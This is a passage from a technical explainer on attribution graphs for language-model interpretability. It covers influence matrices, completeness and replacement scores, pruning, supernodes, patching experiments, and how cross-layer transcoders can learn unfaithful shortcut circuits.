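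Dunefsky and colleagues had already derived this rule for a transcoder without errors, and suggested adding error nodes to account for what a transcoder fails to capture. Their algorithm traced paths backwards from a chosen node and kept only the strongest few at each length, so it could miss many weak paths that mattered in combination. Ameisen and colleagues instead compute the edges first and then decide what to discard. This is practical because one backward pass through the model gives all the incoming edges of a target exactly. Hanna and colleagues contrast this with older methods, which were either slow, because they switched off each active feature in turn and reran the model, or less accurate, because they estimated the effects from gradients.

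This exactness depends on treating the attention weights as fixed, so no edge in the graph can show how a word changes where the model attends. In the acronym graph, "National" has hardly any influence on "DAG". Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the word matters mainly through its effect on attention.

### From edges to influence

An edge shows only a direct effect, but many important effects are indirect. In the acronym example, features for "Digital" promote features for saying a D in the right place, which promote a "say DAG" feature, which promotes the output. Measuring a node's overall effect on the output therefore requires following every path between them.

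Ameisen and colleagues put the edges into a matrix with one row per target and one column per source. They replace every edge with its absolute value and divide each row by its total, so that the inputs to each node add up to 1. If A is the resulting matrix, then A² holds the combined strength of all two-step paths between each pair of nodes, A³ that of all three-step paths, and so on. The influence over paths of every length is

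B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix. The series comes to an end because edges only run from earlier layers to later ones. A node's influence on the output is its entry in the output's row of B. When there are several candidate outputs, the software averages their rows, weighted by probability.

A graph with one token, two features, two error nodes and one output is small enough to work out by hand. Suppose the inputs, after normalisation, are these:

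| Target | From the token | From feature 1 | From feature 2 | From error 1 | From error 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | 0.8 | – | – | 0.2 | – |
| Feature 2 | 0.1 | 0.6 | – | – | 0.3 |
| Output | – | 0.2 | 0.7 | – | 0.1 |

It is easiest to start at the output and work backwards, multiplying along each path and adding up the paths:

```
feature 2:  0.7                      = 0.70
feature 1:  0.2 + 0.70 × 0.6         = 0.62
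token:      0.62 × 0.8 + 0.70 × 0.1  = 0.566
error 1:    0.62 × 0.2               = 0.124
error 2:    0.1 + 0.70 × 0.3         = 0.31
```

These numbers are also probabilities in a random walk. The walk starts at the output and repeatedly steps back to an input, chosen with probability equal to its share, until it reaches a node with no inputs. It passes through feature 1 with probability 0.62 and ends at the token with probability 0.566.

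Because influence is computed from absolute values, a node that works against the output can have as much influence as one that promotes it. If a feature receives +5 from one source and −4 from another, its pre-activation is only 1, but the sources get shares of 56% and 44%. Ameisen and colleagues mention setting negative edges to zero as an alternative, which would give the positive source a 100% share in this example.

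### Replacement and completeness

Every walk in the worked graph ends at the token or at one of the errors, so the influences of the token and the errors add up to 1. The *replacement score* is the share of influence that traces back to tokens, which here is the token's influence, 0.566. The errors account for the other 0.434.

The *completeness score* looks at individual inputs instead of whole paths. Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, define it as the fraction of each node's input that comes from features or tokens, weighted by the node's influence on the output. Only nodes that have inputs can count towards this average, which here means the two features and the output. The output's influence on itself is zero in B, so it needs a weight from elsewhere. Ameisen and colleagues' code for pruning graphs has the same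 problem and uses the output's probability. When there is only one output, its probability cancels out and the weight can be 1. The non-error shares are 0.8 for feature 1, 0.7 for feature 2 and 0.9 for the output, so completeness is

(0.62 × 0.8 + 0.70 × 0.7 + 1 × 0.9) / (0.62 + 0.70 + 1) = 1.886 / 2.32 ≈ 0.81

The score depends on which nodes are included in the average. Without the output node, it would be 0.75. A program that also averaged over the token and error nodes, and treated them as error-free because they have no inputs, would report 0.87. Scores from two programs are therefore comparable only if both average over the same nodes.

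Completeness is higher than replacement because it gives partial credit. A path that runs through several features and then begins in an error counts as a complete loss for replacement, while completeness counts only the last link as a loss. The two scores are connected by the length of the random walk. Each walk meets at most one error, since it ends there, so the average number of error steps per walk is 1 minus the replacement score. Dividing by the average number of steps gives the share of steps that land on an error:

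completeness = 1 − (1 − replacement) / (average steps per walk)

The graph in the worked example averages 2.32 steps per walk, and 1 − 0.434 / 2.32 is again 0.81. If the share of error steps stays the same, a graph with longer walks has a lower replacement score.

### Scores and path lengths on the 18-layer model

Ameisen and colleagues give scores for one prompt, "Examiner interviews are available via", which the 18-layer model completes with "telephone". They used transcoders of both kinds with 10 million features each:

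| | Completeness | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| CLT | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Per-layer transcoders | 0.78 | 0.37 |

The two graphs have almost the same completeness score, but the CLT graph has a much higher replacement score. Path length can explain this difference. If the scores follow the definitions above, the formula gives about 2.0 steps per walk for the CLT graph and 2.9 for the per-layer graph. The risk of landing on an error at each step is similar, at 20% for the CLT graph and 22% for the per-layer graph, but walks through the per-layer graph take more steps and so are more likely to reach an error.

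This is only one prompt, but Ameisen and colleagues saw a similar pattern on average over a test set of 260. Switching from per-layer transcoders to CLTs improved the scores most, and adding features brought large but diminishing gains. They compared CLTs and per-layer transcoders with equal numbers of features, not parameters, which favours the CLTs.

They also measured path length directly, as the average number of edges between the tokens and the output, weighted by influence. In the worked graph, the two-step paths from the token have a total influence of 0.23 and the three-step path has 0.336, so the average path length is (2 × 0.23 + 3 × 0.336) / 0.566, or about 2.6. On the analogy "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", where the answer is "Denmark", the average was 2.3 for the CLT and 3.7 for the per-layer transcoders.

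Much of the difference comes from repetition. The per-layer graph of this analogy has a path of length seven consisting only of Copenhagen features, while the CLT graph has Copenhagen features only in layer 1. Such chains probably have a function in the underlying model. Residual stream vectors grow longer from layer to layer in many models, including this one, so a model has to keep amplifying information that later additions would otherwise drown out. Replacing the chain with one CLT feature also makes the graph more robust, because a reader can't trace a chain back to the token if one link is missing.

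But a short path in the graph doesn't mean the underlying model took few steps. In the per-layer graph, the Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, and then Copenhagen and Denmark features keep reinforcing each other. The CLT graph shows none of this. If the underlying model works this way, the CLT graph is easier to read because it omits part of the mechanism.

### Pruning

Ameisen and colleagues prune the full graph in two stages. First, they rank the nodes by influence on the output and keep the top ones until these account for 80% of the total influence. Then they score each remaining edge by multiplying its normalised strength by the influence of its target, and keep the top edges until these account for 98% of the total edge score. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one in 500 edges. They chose both thresholds by hand to balance keeping the important paths against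 keeping the graph readable.

Anything that pruning removes counts as an error when they score the pruned graph. They published the results for another acronym prompt at four node thresholds:

| Share of node influence kept | Nodes | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

The first cut, from 236 nodes to 137, removes 42% of the nodes but lowers completeness by only 0.04. Going from 137 to 55 lowers it by another 0.13, and from 55 to 27 by another 0.12. In the last row, more than two-fifths of the weighted inputs come from outside the graph. The best threshold depends on the purpose. A researcher who wants a first idea of the mechanism may find 27 nodes enough, but one who wants to argue that nothing important is missing will need many more.

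Removing a single central node can lower the scores far more than these averages, especially the replacement score. If feature 1 were removed from the worked graph, the token could reach the output only through its weak edge to feature 2. Replacement would drop from 0.566 to 0.07 and completeness from 0.81 to 0.45. The algorithm wouldn't remove such an influential node, but a person simplifying the graph by hand might.

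A simpler method is to delete every edge below a fixed strength, as *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) does for a 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model that takes images and text. This needs no influence matrix, but it keeps strong edges between features that have little effect on the output, and it can delete weak edges that lead to important features.

On long prompts, even computing the full graph becomes impractical. The number of active features grows in proportion to prompt length, and the number of possible edges grows roughly with the square of prompt length. Haiku's largest CLT has 235 active features per token, so a 1,000-token prompt would have about 235,000 feature nodes. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* caps its graphs at the 7,500 most influential features, which a 32-token prompt would reach at Haiku's rate. Ameisen and colleagues have a similar procedure for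 long prompts. They start at the output, repeatedly trace back from the most influential nodes found so far, and stop at a set number of nodes.

Der and colleagues tried to avoid the growth by giving up detail. They trained sparse autoencoders on Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-7B, using the model's average activity over each turn of a conversation instead of its activity on each token. They estimate that a four-layer graph of a ten-turn, 250-token conversation would need about 5,000 nodes instead of 128,000. Their main example is a 14-turn conversation in which the model first refuses requests, then complies, and finally produces repetitive nonsense. Its graph had 7,239 nodes and 10.4 million edges, and pruning with the usual thresholds still left about 1,300 nodes and 110,000 edges. Averaging over each turn makes it feasible to graph long conversations, but it can't show which word in a turn influenced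 the output.

### Grouping features into supernodes

A pruned graph is still hard to read, partly because several features often play the same role. In the acronym example, three features are active on "Digital", each responding to the word in different spellings or contexts. Only the word's first letter, D, matters for this prompt, and all three features have positive edges to the same later features. Ameisen and colleagues therefore combined them into one supernode.

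A researcher first has to work out what each feature responds to. Early features are usually the easiest to interpret, since many of them respond to one word or a few related ones. Late features that promote particular next words are also usually easy. Features in the middle layers are more abstract, so researchers look at the texts that activate them, the tokens they promote and the features they connect to. Ameisen and colleagues sometimes began with labels from a language model but found human labels more reliable.

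There is no fixed rule for which features belong in a supernode. Ameisen and colleagues grouped features by the contexts they respond to, their effects on the output or their connections, depending on what they wanted to show. They generally wanted the members of a supernode to promote one another and to push later nodes in the same direction. When they computed edges between supernodes, they gave less weight to members that get most of their input from within their own group. They also tried automatic clustering, based on decoder vectors or on the edges of the graph, but no single method produced all the groupings they needed, since the right grouping depends on the prompt. For example, the three "Digital" features belong together when the prompt involves an acronym, but they might need to be kept separate when it asks about spelling or capitalisation.

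Interpreting an attribution graph by hand takes an experienced researcher about two hours per prompt, according to an estimate cited by Birardi and Paulo (2026). *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, their paper, proposes a way to automate this. A language model identifies the main concepts in the prompt and writes four or five similar sentences about them. The software then records which words in these sentences activate each feature most strongly, and fixed rules sort the features into four roles. Features in the first three roles respond to one particular word, to several related words, or diffusely to a whole relationship such as containment. Features in the fourth are active on function words just before a concept, which suggests that they help the model say that concept. Features with the same role and name form a supernode.

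The extra sentences can correct a misleading first impression of a feature. On the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", one feature appeared to respond to the word "is". In the extra sentences it was also active on "the" and "as", typically just before the word "capital", so its label under the rules was "say capital".

Birardi and Paulo compared their result for this prompt on Gemma 2 2B with a graph that people had annotated on Neuronpedia:

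| | Features | Supernodes | Completeness | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic grouping | 458 | 8 | 0.83 | 0.53 |
| Human grouping | 21 | 5 | 0.70 | 0.30 |

The automatic version scores higher, but this doesn't show that its grouping is better, because it contains 22 times as many features and anything outside the groups lowers a graph's score. When Birardi and Paulo used the groups to change the model's answer from another state's capital to Austin, the automatic version succeeded for 40 of 49 states and the human version for 38, while randomly chosen features never succeeded. The human version was thus almost as effective with far fewer features, although both versions relied on automatic groups for the other 49 states.

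The method was less consistent on other kinds of question. With the best combination of groups and a tuned strength for each pair, similar swaps worked in 78% of cases for book authors but only 19% for painters' first names. All four kinds of question tested were short factual ones with a clear intermediate step, so it is unknown whether the four roles would suit a refusal or a long argument.

Published diagrams usually show even less than the pruned graph. Ameisen and colleagues leave out parts they consider necessary but uninteresting, such as features that recognise a prompt as a maths problem. They chose not to score these simplified diagrams. The completeness of 0.70 for the acronym prompt applies to a graph with 55 nodes. A diagram with half a dozen boxes drawn from that graph would almost certainly score lower.

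### What a high score leaves open

Both scores count every feature as explained, whether or not anyone understands it. For example, a graph built from all of a model's raw neurons would have no error nodes, because the neurons reproduce the MLP outputs exactly. It would score 1.0 on both measures but still be unreadable. The scores are informative only if the transcoder's features are sparse and interpretable, which researchers have to establish separately.

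The usual ways of checking whether features correspond to anything the model uses can mislead. Shi and colleagues describe a 2026 experiment in which Korznikov and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders whose feature directions could barely move from their random starting values. These autoencoders did almost as well as fully trained ones on several common evaluations. The experiment concerned autoencoders rather than attribution graphs, but it is a reason not to treat a good score as proof.

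A high score also doesn't show that the underlying model follows the paths in the graph. Researchers have to test that by changing features and measuring the effects. Der and colleagues found that replacement and completeness scores both rose as conversations got longer, while the match between edge strengths and the measured effects of changing a feature got worse. Their autoencoder edges are approximations, unlike the exact edges of a transcoder graph, so this conflict may be milder for transcoders.

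A low score is easier to interpret, because it means that much of the influence comes from nodes nobody can read. In the worst cases, errors hide the whole computation. Ameisen and colleagues use the scores mainly to find prompts on which their method does badly and to compare versions of their transcoders, not as something to maximise. *CLT-Forge* reports that training transcoders directly for a high replacement score gave unstable and noisy results.

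### Comparing scores between models

Published scores can't be compared between small and large models to see whether the method loses coverage with size. *CLT-Forge* reports a replacement score of about 0.8 and a completeness of about 0.95 on GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B, well above the 0.61 and 0.80 on Ameisen and colleagues' example, even though its CLTs reproduce the MLP outputs less accurately than theirs. Differences in the prompts are a likely reason. The published *CLT-Forge* example, with a replacement score of 0.77, uses the simple sentence 'The opposite of "large" is', while Ameisen and colleagues' example uses a phrase from patent correspondence. The groups may also differ in whether they pruned the graph before scoring it.

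Giving both models the same prompts solves only part of the problem, because a prompt that a small model can barely complete may be trivial for a large one, which might then need only a few well-covered features. Researchers can instead choose prompts separately for each model, so that the large model gets harder ones. For example, they can use prompts that the model gets right with less than 80% confidence, as Ameisen and colleagues did. A careful comparison would report results from both methods, because they measure different things.

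Prompt length can distort scores in either direction. Der and colleagues found that scores rose with length but could only guess why. One of their guesses is that longer conversations spread the computation over more features. A cap on the number of nodes lowers scores as prompts get longer if the software counts untraced features as errors, as Ameisen and colleagues' procedure for long prompts does. A model with more active features per token reaches the cap at a shorter prompt length, so comparisons should use prompts of equal length that stay below the cap for both models.

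The score also rises with the number of features in the transcoder. Using the same number for both models would favour the smaller model, but nobody knows how many more features the larger one would need for a fair comparison. One solution is to train transcoders of several sizes for each model and compare the curves of score against number of features, at similar values of L0.

Depth makes the replacement score in particular hard to compare between models, because longer paths lower the score even when the transcoders are equally good at each step. Suppose that 10% of the steps in a random walk land on an error in both a small and a large model, and that the average walk takes two steps in the small model and four in the large one. The formula then gives replacement scores of 0.8 and 0.6. Reporting completeness and path length along with replacement helps distinguish the effect of longer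 paths from worse coverage.

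## Testing whether the graph shows the model's own mechanism

A coverage score measures how much of a graph consists of readable features, but not whether the underlying model reaches its answer by the steps in the graph. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) compares a replacement model to a model organism, an animal that biologists study in place of another. Conclusions about the replacement model apply to the underlying model only if the two are alike in the relevant way. Researchers often question this assumption but seldom test it. For attribution graphs, the main test is to change a feature's contribution inside the underlying model and check whether the effects match the graph.

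### Why an exact match proves little

The local replacement model gives exactly the same output as the underlying model on the original prompt, however bad its transcoder is, because error terms make up the difference. The software computes these terms once for the prompt and then holds them constant. Suppose a component computes x² and its replacement computes 2x. At x = 3 the results are 9 and 6, so the error term is 3. If the input changes to x = 4, the component gives 16, but the replacement plus the same error term gives 11. Ameisen and colleagues similarly compare the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function at one point and departs from it further away. To compare the two models' mechanisms, researchers therefore have to perturb both and check whether they respond in the same way.

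### Constrained and iterative patching

Subtracting what a CLT feature writes at each layer while the model runs is an obvious way to disturb the model, but it can count the feature's effect twice. Suppose a feature writes one unit to layer 2 and one to layer 3, and that in the underlying model the unit in layer 3 appears only because layer 3's MLP reads the one in layer 2. Removing the unit from layer 2 then also removes the one in layer 3, so subtracting the feature's contribution to layer 3 as well leaves −1 there instead of 0. Such errors can add up over many layers.

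Ameisen and colleagues avoid this with *constrained patching*:

1. They run the underlying model on the prompt and record its attention weights and the output of every MLP.
2. They choose a feature, a steering factor M and a last layer ℓ for the intervention. A factor of 0 removes the feature, and −1 reverses it.
3. They run the model again. Up to layer ℓ, they overwrite each MLP's output with the recorded output plus the change in the feature's contribution.
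4. After layer ℓ, the real MLPs compute their outputs as usual from the altered residual stream. The attention weights stay at their recorded values.
5. They compare the later features and the output probabilities with those from the first run.

If y_k is the recorded output of layer k's MLP, z the feature's original activation and d_k its decoder vector for that layer, the output in step 3 is

y′_k = y_k + (M − 1) · z · d_k

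With M = −1, this subtracts twice the feature's original contribution. The rest of each output is recorded, so the MLPs up to layer ℓ can't respond to the change, which prevents double counting. However, the experiment also suppresses any real responses in those layers.

*Iterative patching* lets these reactions happen, but computes them with the transcoder. The software recomputes the features layer by layer within the range, so that changing one feature can change later ones, and then passes the resulting residual stream to the underlying model. This captures more of a feature's effect if the replacement model computes the intermediate steps correctly. But each round of encoding and decoding adds error, and the experiment partly assumes what it is meant to test. Ameisen and colleagues therefore prefer constrained patching for checking a graph.

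### Which predictions can fail

Even constrained patching confirms some parts of a graph almost automatically. Suppose feature A has an edge of strength 0.6 to feature B, and a researcher reverses the sign of A's activation in all the layers before B's. This subtracts twice A's contribution, so B's pre-activation will fall by 1.2, give or take a small shift from changes in normalisation, because the experiment uses the same decoder vectors, attention weights and encoder vector that produced the edge. The same would happen with two arbitrary vectors that the underlying model doesn't use for anything.

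Suppose the graph has a chain from A to B to C to the word "Austin". Suppressing A lowers B automatically, as Ameisen and colleagues point out, but C and "Austin" also fall only if the underlying model's own MLPs respond to the altered stream in the way that the features describe. These *knock-on effects* can fail to appear, so observing them is evidence about the underlying model.

A missing connection can also be informative. In the Michael Jordan graph, suppressing either the "sport" group or the "Michael Jordan" group affected the answer strongly but affected the other group less. This is what one would expect if the graph's two routes run in parallel.

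### Suppressing a digit in 36 + 59

Ameisen and colleagues tested a more complicated graph on Claude 3.5 Haiku, with the prompt "calc: 36+59=". In simplified form, the graph combines a route for the last digit with one for the rough size of the sum:

```
last digits  6 and 9         →  "_6 + _9"        →  sum ends in 5     →  95
rough sizes  ~30 and ~59     →  rough addition   →  sum is about 92   →  95
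```

The "_6 + _9" features are active when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, so they work like an entry in an addition table. The underscore stands for any preceding digits.

The researchers reversed each group of features in turn. Reversing the "6" group suppressed the whole last-digit route, including the "_6 + _9" features and the features for a sum ending in 5. The size route stayed mostly intact, and the model confidently answered 98, which has the correct tens digit but the wrong last digit. Reversing the features for rough size suppressed the later size features and left the last-digit route unaffected.

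The model might have added the remaining digit to itself, but this explains only one of the two answers. With the 6 suppressed, adding 9 to itself gives 18, which matches the last digit of the model's answer, 98. With the "9" group suppressed, adding 6 to itself should give an answer of 92, but the model answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading much into such numerical patterns.

The experiment therefore supports the graph's separation into two routes, a prediction that could have failed and held in both directions. But the graph didn't predict which wrong digit would appear, and the explanation found afterwards for 98 failed on the next case. Reversing the later groups also had less specific effects. Reversing the "_6 + _9" features spread the model's answers over about five numbers, and reversing the features for a sum ending in 95 spread them more widely.

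The acronym prompt gave a similar result on the 18-layer model. When Ameisen and colleagues reversed the features for "Group" in "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", the probability of "DAG" fell from 99% to 1%. The most likely output became "ADA", at 85%, followed by "DAM" and "DAN". All three contain D and A but no G, although "ADA" has the D and A in the wrong positions.

### How well graphs predict effects in general

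Researchers choose case studies partly because their graphs make sense, so good results there may not be typical. Ameisen and colleagues therefore ran broader tests on the 18-layer model. They removed every feature in the graphs of 20 prompts, one at a time, and measured how much the model's output probabilities changed. A feature's influence in the graph and its direct edge to the output both predicted this change better than its activation did. Influence predicted it best, so the indirect paths it includes evidently add information.

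For pairs of features, they then compared the earlier feature's influence on the later one in the graph with how much the later one changed when they removed the earlier one. The rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 would mean that the two measures put the pairs in the same order and 0 that they were unrelated. Few pairs had a strong influence in the graph but no measured effect, or the reverse.

This correlation is good evidence that graphs help researchers find features that matter, but the test is fairly easy to pass. It compares rankings rather than amounts and ignores whether an effect was positive or negative. It also includes direct connections, which constrained patching confirms almost automatically, so the correlation for indirect effects alone could well be lower.

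A stricter test is to make the same change to the local replacement model and the underlying model, then compare the effects at later layers. Ameisen and colleagues altered the residual stream at one token position by changing an earlier feature, adding a feature's encoder vector, or adding a random vector. At each later layer, they subtracted the original stream from the altered one to get a vector of changes for each model.

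One layer after the disturbance, the predicted and actual changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction. For the largest CLT, it ranged from about 0.6 to 0.8 depending on the layer and the type of disturbance. The normalised squared error was about 0.4, on a scale where a perfect prediction scores 0 and predicting no change scores 1. With a cosine similarity of 0.8, the error can't be lower than 1 − 0.8² = 0.36 even if the predicted change has the ideal size, so most of the error at this point comes from the predicted direction.

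Over the following layers, the predicted direction of the change gradually became less accurate, and its predicted size could become wildly wrong, especially with larger CLTs. The larger CLTs also did slightly worse on direction, so adding features improved coverage but, if anything, made the replacement react less like the underlying model.

Ameisen and colleagues suspect that frozen normalisation explains the errors in size. The underlying model rescales its vectors when they grow, but the local replacement model keeps the scaling factors from the original prompt. They found that its predictions were good a few layers after a disturbance but much worse many layers later. This is a concern for larger models because they usually have more layers over which errors can build up.

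A graph can lose accuracy with depth even if the transcoder is perfect. The blog post *One Nonlinearity Left* shows this with an artificial network of eight layers and 96 features per layer, in which the features are the whole mechanism, so there is no approximation error. After one feature in layer 1 was suppressed, the cosine similarity between the graph's predictions and the actual changes was 0.997 one layer later, 0.796 after two layers and 0.483 after six. Unfreezing normalisation explained little of this decline. About 20 features per layer had crossed their activation thresholds, and a graph has no edges for features that were inactive on the original prompt. Ameisen and colleagues' local replacement model did let inactive features switch on, so this effect can't explain the decline they measured. It would add to that decline when someone uses a graph's edges to predict the effects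 of a large intervention.

### Strong interventions and the best layer

The case studies succeed more often than these results suggest, partly because their tests are less strict. Ameisen and colleagues usually changed whole groups of features and checked only whether other groups and the model's answer moved in the expected direction.

The interventions also had to be strong. Setting features to zero often didn't change the answer, so the researchers reversed them instead. For the acronym prompt, reversing the "say _A" group had only a minor effect, and a clear effect required a factor of −5. When they switched on a feature that the prompt had not activated, they often gave it a much higher activation than it normally reaches.

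Their explanation is that an intervention captures only part of a mechanism, even if the graph is right. Other features and the error terms may carry some of the same information. For example, the "say _A" group contained one feature, while "say D_" contained six. This is plausible, but a large intervention can also put the model in a state that no ordinary text would produce. An effect at −5 shows that a direction *can* influence the answer, but it doesn't show that the direction did so on the original prompt.

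Another problem is that the choice of layer can produce false positives. Constrained patching needs a last layer ℓ, and Ameisen and colleagues generally tried many and reported the one with the largest effect. If an irrelevant feature had a 5% chance of seeming to work at any one layer, the chance of at least one success in 17 independent attempts would be 1 − 0.95¹⁷, or 58%. Neighbouring layers give similar results, so the real risk is smaller, but it is still higher than for a single test.

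Researchers can reduce both problems by applying the same factor and the same search over layers to random features, as Birardi and Paulo did with random groups when they swapped state capitals, and by choosing the layer on some prompts and testing it on others. Sometimes the graph also predicts which layers should work. In the acronym graph, the "Analytics" features act mainly through groups in layer 13 and later. Reversing them should therefore have its full effect if the intervention ends just before layer 13, and less if it ends later, because the recorded outputs then prevent the later groups from reacting. Finding this pattern would be better evidence than finding a large effect at one layer.

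### A circuit that a CLT rewrites

All these tests check for unfaithfulness after training. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (ICML 2026) argues that training CLTs encourages unfaithfulness. According to the paper, a CLT can replace a multi-step circuit with a sum of single steps that gives the same outputs.

The researchers show this with a network small enough to build by hand. It has four inputs, a, b, c and d, which can each be +1 or −1, and it determines whether a differs from b *and* c differs from d. The first layer has four neurons:

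```
e = ReLU(a − b − 1)        g = ReLU(c − d − 1)
f = ReLU(b − a − 1)        h = ReLU(d − c − 1)
```

ReLU turns negative values into zero. If a is 1 and b is −1, then e is 1 and f is 0. If a and b are equal, both are 0. The second layer has one neuron:

i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

If both pairs differ, the sum of the first four is 2 and i is 1. Otherwise i is 0. So the network first compares each pair and then combines the results.

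The researchers trained a CLT on all 16 possible inputs. With enough features and pressure towards sparsity, it reproduced both layers perfectly using eight first-layer features and no second-layer features. Four of the features each activated on one of the four input combinations for which the answer is yes, and wrote the correct values for both layers at once. The other four each activated on a pair with equal values. The CLT had replaced the two-step calculation with a lookup table. Per-layer transcoders, whose features can't write to later layers, kept both steps.

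None of the measures of fit or coverage would detect this, because the reconstruction error is zero on every input, so there are no error nodes and the replacement score is a perfect 1. An intervention does detect it. Erasing e, f, g and h before the second layer reads them leaves the real network unable to compute the answer. According to the CLT's graph, erasing them should make no difference, because the answer comes straight from the inputs.

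### Why the sparsity penalty favours the shortcut

The reason lies in how training counts features. Suppose that a model computes B from A in one layer and C from B in the next. A faithful CLT needs a feature that reads A and writes B, and another that reads B and writes C. The shortcut needs only one feature, which reads A and writes both. If every activation, every decoder vector's length and the constant c in the penalty equal 1, the costs compare like this:

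| Way of counting | Two faithful features | One shortcut feature |
|---|---|---|
| TopK: number of active features | 2 | 1 |
| Activation × norm of all decoder vectors | 2 | √2 ≈ 1.41 |
| Tanh penalty, before multiplying by λ | 2 × 0.76 = 1.52 | tanh(1.41) ≈ 0.89 |

The shortcut has a lower penalty in every row. The second row shows why penalising the decoder vectors doesn't prevent it. Concatenating two vectors of length 1 gives a vector of length √2, not 2, so having a feature write to another layer increases the penalty less than adding a new feature would.

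This advantage is limited because a lookup table needs a feature for each case, and the number of cases can grow very quickly. With ten pairs instead of two, 2¹⁰ = 1,024 input combinations give the answer yes, and the table needs a feature for each, while the two-step network needs only 21 neurons. The penalty counts only active features, so it doesn't directly penalise a large table, but a CLT has a limited number of features. Shortcuts should therefore be most common where a few cases cover most of the training text, such as familiar phrases and well-known facts. More features also leave more room for tables, which might be one reason larger CLTs reacted slightly less faithfully in Ameisen and colleagues' tests, though those tests can't establish the cause.

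### Signs of the same problem in language models

The problem is harder to show in a real language model because nobody knows the true circuit, and the paper calls its evidence preliminary. In CLTs trained on GPT-2, the first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later layers. Per-layer transcoders trained in almost the same way had similar numbers in every layer. On Gemma 2 2B, nearly all the contributions in a CLT's graphs came from the first two layers, whereas those in per-layer transcoder graphs were spread evenly across layers. However, different groups trained the two Gemma transcoders, so differences in training may explain some of that contrast.

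Zhuo and colleagues found a milder version of the pattern in Qwen3-8B. When their CLT could distribute 360 active features freely over 36 layers, it used 13.8 per token in layer 3, where reconstruction is easy, and only 0.9 in the last layer. But it used the most, 14.4, in layer 16, which is among the hardest to reconstruct. A CLT for a larger model evidently doesn't have to concentrate its active features in the first layers. Feature counts also can't distinguish a shortcut from a concept that actually persists from an early layer to a late one.

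An example from Gemma 2 2B shows how much the choice of transcoder can matter. The MIT software licence contains the words "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or sell", and the model predicts "sell". The per-layer graph contains features for words about selling and others that promote present-tense verbs in lists. When the researchers suppressed the verb features, the model predicted "selling", and the same intervention had a similar effect on an invented licence. The verb features were active on 11 of 20 new texts with lists of verbs and on none of 20 texts without such lists. This suggests that the model combines general grammar with some memory of the licence.

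The researchers found no counterpart to the verb features in the CLT's graph, which connects the output mainly to features in the first two layers. A reader who saw only that graph would conclude that the model had simply memorised the text. The interventions favour the per-layer account, since the verb features affect the underlying model on text it can't have memorised. But this is a single case, and the CLT may have failed to learn one feature, which would be a gap in coverage rather than a systematic bias.

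The same question arises for the analogy "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:" on the 18-layer model, where only the per-layer graph shows Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that the CLT is unfaithful here to the extent that the underlying model really works this way. Suppressing "Denmark" halfway through the model could help settle the question. If the reinforcement is real, this should weaken "Copenhagen" in later layers, which nobody would expect from the CLT graph.

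### The case for CLTs

The ability to skip layers also makes CLTs useful, because it shortens the paths in a graph and avoids long chains of near-copies that one missing feature can break. If several layers work together on a single step, showing them as one feature is a valid simplification. This case is hard to distinguish from one with a real intermediate step, but one test is to block what the first layer passes to the next. If the later layers were only amplifying a signal, much of the effect should remain, but if they depended on an intermediate result, the computation should fail.

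Ameisen and colleagues' disturbance tests also give CLTs some support. CLTs and per-layer transcoders did about equally well on direction. Per-layer transcoders had a smaller error one layer after the disturbance, but errors in the largest ones built up slightly faster after several layers. If CLTs were generally much less faithful, the gap would probably be clearer. However, an average over many disturbances could still miss a few important steps that a CLT had skipped.

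Per-layer transcoders aren't a neutral standard either, since they can also learn shortcuts. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, trained ordinary transcoders to copy a network that computes the absolute value of each input coordinate separately. They normally found the right solution, with one feature for each coordinate's positive values and one for its negative values. But when a single input vector, with 1 in the first three positions and 0 everywhere else, made up 5% of the training data, the transcoder learned a feature just for that vector, although the network treated it like any other. Using one feature instead of three made the explanation sparser.

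Olah argues that a transcoder's mechanism can differ only so much from the real model's, because the transcoder has to match the model after every step. Similarly, two sorting programs whose memory agrees after every operation are probably using the same algorithm. This argument is weaker for CLTs. In the network with four inputs, the CLT matched both layers' outputs exactly but computed the second without using the first.

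### Possible remedies

Olah suggests training transcoders to match the *Jacobian* of the layer they replace, meaning how strongly each output responds to a small change in each input. In the absolute-value network, changing the first input affects only the first output. The feature that memorised the repeated input links three inputs to three outputs, so its Jacobian is wrong even though its output is right. Computing the whole Jacobian for a large layer would be expensive, but training can compare the responses to random small changes instead:

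‖J_MLP v − J_transcoder v‖²

where v is a random vector. Adding this term removed the memorising feature, though a few other features remained slightly distorted. Olah presents the result as preliminary, and doubts that a perfect match would even be desirable in a real model. If neurons are shared between concepts, part of the Jacobian is interference that a transcoder should leave out.

Shabalin and Piotrowski used the Jacobian to examine existing per-layer transcoders on Gemma 3 4B. The features that matched the real MLP best were mostly near-copies of single neurons. The other features matched less well and varied more between training runs. In one set of transcoders with about 32,000 features, 94% of the neuron-like features reappeared when training started from a different random state, compared with about 9% of the rest. A feature that depends on the random starting point can still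 be readable and useful, but it is weak evidence that the underlying model has a distinct part corresponding to it.

Other proposals address the shortcuts in CLTs directly. Training could penalise each decoder vector separately, so that writing to two layers incurs twice the penalty of writing to one. In an informal trial on Qwen3 models, this made little difference to how active features were distributed over the layers. Another option is to let features write only to the next few layers. In an 80-layer model, a window of five layers would need about an eighth of the decoder vectors, so training would also take less compute. Shortcuts could still form within a window, but a feature in the first layer could no longer write directly to the last.

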